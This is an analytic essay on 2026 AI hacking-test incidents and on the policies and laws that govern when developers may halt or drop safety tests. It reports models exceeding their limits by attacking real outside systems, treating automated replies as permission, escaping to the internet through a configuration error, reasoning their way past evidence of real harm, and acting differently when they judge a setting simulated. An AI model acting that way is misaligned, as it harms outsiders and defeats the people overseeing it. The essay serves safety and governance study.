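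Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused material that earlier ones had left online. If they had been independent, a gap this large would be unlikely to be due to chance. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often either model would take such actions elsewhere.

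### When the harm is the finding

A model that breaks into a real company during a test shows that it can do so. Outsiders don't have to guess at the danger from the testers' fear of the test, as they do when a ship trial is cancelled. Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the Hugging Face breach showed OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. By contrast, even if a third explosion had wrecked equipment on USS Milwaukee, people could still have argued about whether the ship would survive in combat.

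Testers also learned whether a model would harm outsiders to finish a task, which they had not set out to measure. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of anything this serious. The company had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. Its researchers later reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident and varied the evidence that the internet was real. When the evidence was stronger, the model wrote more about possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

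Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and withdrew its earlier explanation. Perkin-Elmer had also blamed its equipment when it saw signs of the flaw in Hubble's mirror, but Anthropic kept investigating and published the correction itself.

The incidents were very informative, but that would not justify repeating them. The outsiders bore the risk without having agreed to take part, like the people living beside the track in the brake example.

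### Whether the halts were deferrals

A halt is clearly temporary if the organisation says what has to happen before testing can restart. If it doesn't, the halt can become permanent without anyone deciding to end the testing.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. When it announced this a week later, it described what it would improve but set no condition for restarting, so outsiders could not be sure in early August that the halt was temporary. Anthropic did not publish the conditions until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when the tests were already running again. The internal tests had stopped only briefly. For external tests of unreleased models, Anthropic now asked its partners to seal the environment, check it before each evaluation, tell the model what it may attack and monitor every run live.

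Anthropic had also paused some of the riskier environments in which it trains unreleased models. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August. Some environments were still waiting for human review and others for better monitoring software, with no date set for restarting them.

OpenAI's first halt was similar. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused runs in its research clusters in which a model could execute code or use certain tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI then reviewed the work case by case, and that in late August some of it was still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI also monitored researchers' runs more closely and expected them to pause a run if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. The monitoring seems a small burden compared with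 another breach, since it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the runs it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

In September OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The halt was therefore a deferral, but the condition for resuming was vague because only OpenAI could tell when it was confident enough.

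The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training and internal use of the models on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Its statement did not mention evaluation separately, but evaluation presumably resumed too, since it requires running the models. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take some effort.

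An outside check would make this kind of restart more convincing. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the repairs.

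AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert on 28 July and stopped all related evaluations. In its report, it promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, but didn't say which had to be ready before testing resumed. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release on 3 September, so in practice this halt was also a deferral.

### What went unmeasured

Anthropic's external partners could not test the hacking abilities of its unreleased models for up to 39 days. This could matter a great deal if Anthropic released a model during that time without tests it would otherwise have had, but the company identified no such model in its two announcements.

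OpenAI's summer restrictions evidently did not stop the most important tests of Astra, because the company confirmed the model's Critical rating before releasing it. AISI also tested the model before its release but published the results 25 days after the release, so customers who started using Astra on the first day could not take them into account.

The September pause raises a different problem, because Astra was already on the market. OpenAI described restarting only training and internal use, which suggests the public could use the model throughout. Halting a model's evaluation protects outsiders from the evaluation but not from the model's ordinary use, and people affected by that use have to rely on earlier results. The gap in testing may have been small, since OpenAI updated Astra's system card on 22 September, during the pause, though it may have run the tests for that update earlier.

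A developer can avoid the problem with an unreleased model by also holding back its release. OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra at about this time. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models.

### What a simulation can replace

The tests resumed with tighter limits on internet access. Anthropic now expects hacking tests to run without it by default, and AISI requires its staff to justify granting it. OpenAI barred internet access from the training of its most advanced models. Where part of a test used the open internet, these changes replace that part with a more restricted version. Anthropic will still consider internet access for a particular test if it and the outside tester can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

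AISI's test of Astra shows how much researchers can learn from a simulation. The institute recreated the situation that had gone wrong in July, using simulated software projects and maintainers with no connection to live systems. It counted how often a model carried out a complete *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

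AISI could also change one thing at a time, which it could hardly have done with real victims. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say only certain local systems were part of the test, Astra still occasionally attacked others. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

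AISI named *simulation awareness* as the main limitation. A model that detects a simulation may behave differently than it would in the real world, and simulations are hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

Anthropic had the same difficulty when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their behaviour is still a concern, because a model that behaves well only towards systems it recognises as real can cause harm by mistaking a real system for a simulated one even once. Mythos 5 had also written that its surroundings were simulated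 in July, while it was attacking real systems.

The choice of scenario also matters. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks with Astra and counted the serious violations. The first row below shows the totals reported in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

| Simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 internal coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
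| AISI: runs with a complete supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra looks safer than Sol in OpenAI's simulation but more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be right, because Astra may keep to its limits better in ordinary work yet be more willing or more able to complete an attack when a hacking task gets difficult. A developer that ran only one of these simulations could easily misjudge which model to trust.

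Simulated people are another weakness. Astra's 29.2% depends partly on how readily AISI's simulated maintainers accept bad code, and the real maintainer in July did not accept it. AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, had automated protection but no human defenders or real users. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed. A configuration error had also given them an easier starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

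However, AISI called the result a minimum because the models might do better with more computing power or human help. A model's failure in a simulation is weak evidence that it is harmless. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but GPT-6 Astra defeated AISI's hardened network. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or AISI may have given the model more time. The median successful run in AISI's test took almost 43 hours.

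Simulations also go out of date. AISI spent five months building a simulated network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts, so the network can no longer measure how far the strongest models have advanced.

The most important limitation is that simulations may miss kinds of failure nobody has seen yet. AISI knew to simulate a supply-chain attack because a model had attempted one on the live internet, just as drug regulators learned a new warning sign from the rat tumours in case 122. The institute called spotting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question". Monitoring ordinary use could supply some of the missing evidence. OpenAI already monitors its agents during internal work, so it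 could record how many serious violations its simulation predicts and compare that figure with what the monitors find.

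## Who may drop an AI safety test under company policy and law

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to halt their hacking tests in 2026 and when to restart them, and they have similar freedom over most of their safety tests. The Pentagon can skip a live-fire test only if it certifies to Congress that the test would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. AI developers seldom need such a waiver, because the policies and laws that apply to them rarely require a specific test. Most require developers to assess a danger but let them choose how.

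### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, required evaluations every three months. In an October 2024 review posted on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also run some tests without basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. The company thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one encouraged rushed work.

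Anthropic missed the deadline by three days, which hardly matters, and disclosed the lapse itself. But the same company then relaxed the deadline.

At the same time, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. Its staff instead had to make a case that a model was far enough below each danger threshold. This rightly put the burden of proof on them, but it also meant that dropping a particular test no longer broke any rule.

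Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would pose much of the danger anyway.

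Anthropic's chief executive, like the Pentagon's acquisition chief, is responsible for schedule and budget as well as safety. The Responsible Scaling Officer provides a second opinion but works for the same company. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least 200 employees see the full assessment. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

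Anthropic publishes its assessments in a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to describe the evaluations behind it and any noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report. It does not have to list evaluations that the company planned and then dropped, so a reader would have to compare two reports to notice what was missing. The company could easily add a short list of dropped tests, with reasons.

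The policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if one of the models can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and the public version leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

Anthropic has sometimes done more than its policy required. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that this conclusion depended on increasingly subjective judgements. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which the policy required only for models above the threshold. It had already promised such reports for all later frontier models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

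### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership. The company relies largely on automated tests and supplements them with deeper examinations by experts.

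A company can also drop a whole category of tests by revising its framework. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI had changed testing for the spread of disinformation from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the framework is for the most severe harms and that the company handles lesser ones in other ways. But such a revision applies to every later model, so it deserves more scrutiny than a decision about one test.

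Under the framework's most disputed clause, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

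If an attacker can get the same help from an unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. But some attackers may not know about the other model or be able to use it, and two companies could each cite the other's weak safeguards to justify weakening their own. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can easily check it.

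Anthropic's policy is somewhat better on the same argument, because the board and the Trust have to approve a decision that depends on it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes OpenAI's 2025 text as clearer than the old one. But it criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, which leaves little to hold the company to.

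These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from 22 September 2025, according to a comparison of company policies by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The framework is built around "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Before the general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, an internal body must find the argument for its safety adequate. The approver works for the developer, as at the other two companies.

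### The EU code and "similarly safe" models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale attacks. They can choose to show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

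A company that signs the code must fully assess a model's risks before putting it on the market, but it need not repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate". Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in advance, such as a date or an amount of training. If those tests or a serious incident raise concerns, it must look more closely. The company must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework and explain every later change in a log.

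Outside evaluators must also test the model unless the company cannot find a qualified evaluator or shows that the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, according to an online wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Similarity depends partly on whether the two models have comparable benchmark scores. A company also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

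These exceptions are sensible for a minor update, because outside evaluators are scarce and would learn little from testing nearly the same model twice. The exceptions become a problem when a company makes many minor updates.

### Four small updates

Suppose that outside evaluators test a model that scores 40% on a set of 200 hard biology questions. The company then releases four updates, and it treats two models as comparable if their scores are within 5 points of each other. (The scores and the 5-point limit are invented.)

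| Model | Score | Gain over the previous version | Gain over the model that outsiders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 44% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Update 2 | 48% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Update 3 | 52% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Update 4 | 56% | 4 points | 16 points |

If the company compares each update with the previous version, all four qualify as similarly safe and no outsider tests any of them. If it compares each update with the original, only the first qualifies as similarly safe.

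Testing each step separately for statistical significance would not help the company notice the problem. With 200 questions, the gap between two models' scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so any single gain of 4 points could easily be chance. A gain of 16 points is more than three standard errors and almost certainly real.

The exception is therefore safe only if the company has to compare each update with the last model that outsiders tested. In the example, evaluators would test update 2, which would become the new reference. Update 3 would be exempt, and evaluators would test update 4. The company would pay for two outside evaluations instead of four, and no untested model would be more than 5 points ahead of the last tested one. The US nuclear regulator's limit on cumulative risk has the same purpose.

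The code may not allow the weaker comparison. That depends on whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can later serve as the reference for another. The AI Office would have good grounds to object, because Samwald and colleagues require everyone to interpret the code in light of its aim of assessing and reducing risks. The company would still have to assess each model itself, so update 4 would get some testing, but no independent check and possibly no published summary.

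Benchmarks can miss other changes too. Suppose update 3 also lets the model order laboratory supplies online. Its score on written questions might stay the same, although an attacker could now do much more with it. The code directs companies to consider the other software that a model may work with, so a claim of similarity should cover the model's tools as well as its benchmark scores.

Anthropic's policy requires the company to analyse a newly released model separately if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks the company has already analysed publicly. This is a good rule if small updates don't raise the capability level that new models are compared with. But a system card can count as a public analysis, and Anthropic publishes one with most new models, so that level could rise a little with each release.

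### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. The Act doesn't prescribe any particular test. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how involved outside evaluators were.

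A company that skips a test promised in this framework therefore breaks the law. But the company writes the framework, and it can remove the promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1m per violation, less than the $1.9m the large biology trial cost. A company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine, though the bad publicity would probably cost it more. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and disclosure.

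The best-known company policies may not be the ones that these laws enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets California's law and the EU code. This document applies to models that the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. The announcement described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also addresses California's requirements in separate documents. A company could probably drop a test with less legal risk if it had promised to run that test only in its voluntary policy.

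The table compares the main rules as they apply to a developer that wants to leave out a test.

| Rules | Who decides | Accepted grounds | What can replace the test | What the public sees | What reopens the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and Trust if the case relies heavily on comparisons with other developers | No fixed list | A joint analysis of similar models, with reasons for grouping them | A Risk Report every three to six months, with some redactions | Release of a significantly more capable model |
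| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Company leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | A competitor's high-risk release can justify lower requirements | Automated tests, supplemented by expert examination | Reports on capabilities and safeguards at launch | No date in the competitor clause |
| EU code (July 2025) | The company, overseen by the AI Office | An earlier assessment still applies, the model is similarly safe, or no qualified outside evaluator is available | Earlier results and lighter tests | Summaries where needed to reduce risk, but not for similarly safe models | Trigger points that the company chose, or a serious incident |
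| California's law (January 2026) | The company | Whatever its published framework allows | Whatever its published framework allows | The framework, and a report with each new model | A yearly review of the framework |

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The essay argued that developers should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Developers that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later that month also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI said it would let third parties evaluate its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

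Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have desks and computers at the company and about as much access as its own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

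Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Both companies also choose their own reviewers.

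Money could also weaken the evaluators' independence. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture has enough other customers to survive without Anthropic's business, but it might still be reluctant to offend a partner in such a large investment.

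Even METR's terms, as CNA describes them, give it no power to order a test or stop a release. It has less authority than the Pentagon's test office, whose approval is required for the plan that replaces a live-fire test. But if Anthropic cancelled an important evaluation, METR's staff would be well placed to notice and could probably say so publicly, which would have been much harder for any outsider a year earlier.

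### The argument over discretion

Developers have a good reason not to want rules that name particular tests. Anthropic explains in its policy's changelog that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them in advance. Fixed tests may also miss new dangers, or trigger expensive precautions when a model is still harmless. Anthropic's old three-month schedule had led staff to repeat evaluations when they could have been improving them.

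Events have largely supported this. If a law had required testing on AISI's Zero Energy network in January 2026, the test would have been nearly useless by the autumn, when GPT-6.2 Astra could defeat the network. Aircraft regulators had the opposite problem, because they let analyses rely on old data for decades.

Critics reply that the company deciding whether a test is necessary also saves money and time by dropping it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all. His objection applies even if everyone is honest. The train brake company was honest, but it refused a worthwhile test because other people would bear most of the loss from a defect.

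Amodei has accepted part of this criticism. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law covering risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his proposals included independent tests and a government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar thought the plan too weak and called for a ban on AI that people cannot control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, called even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

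The developers' argument justifies letting them choose the test method, but not letting them decide alone whether a question needs an answer. A law could require every developer to find out whether a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, while leaving the choice of test to the developer's staff. A developer that thought no test was worth running would have to explain why to someone who would not benefit from the savings.

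A regulator would be the natural choice to judge a company's explanation for dropping a test, but it would need enough experts to do so. Until such a regulator exists, Anthropic could tell METR whenever it drops or shortens a planned evaluation, and let METR publish a list of these decisions with its comments. Anthropic could still drop or shorten evaluations at its discretion, but outsiders would learn how often it did.
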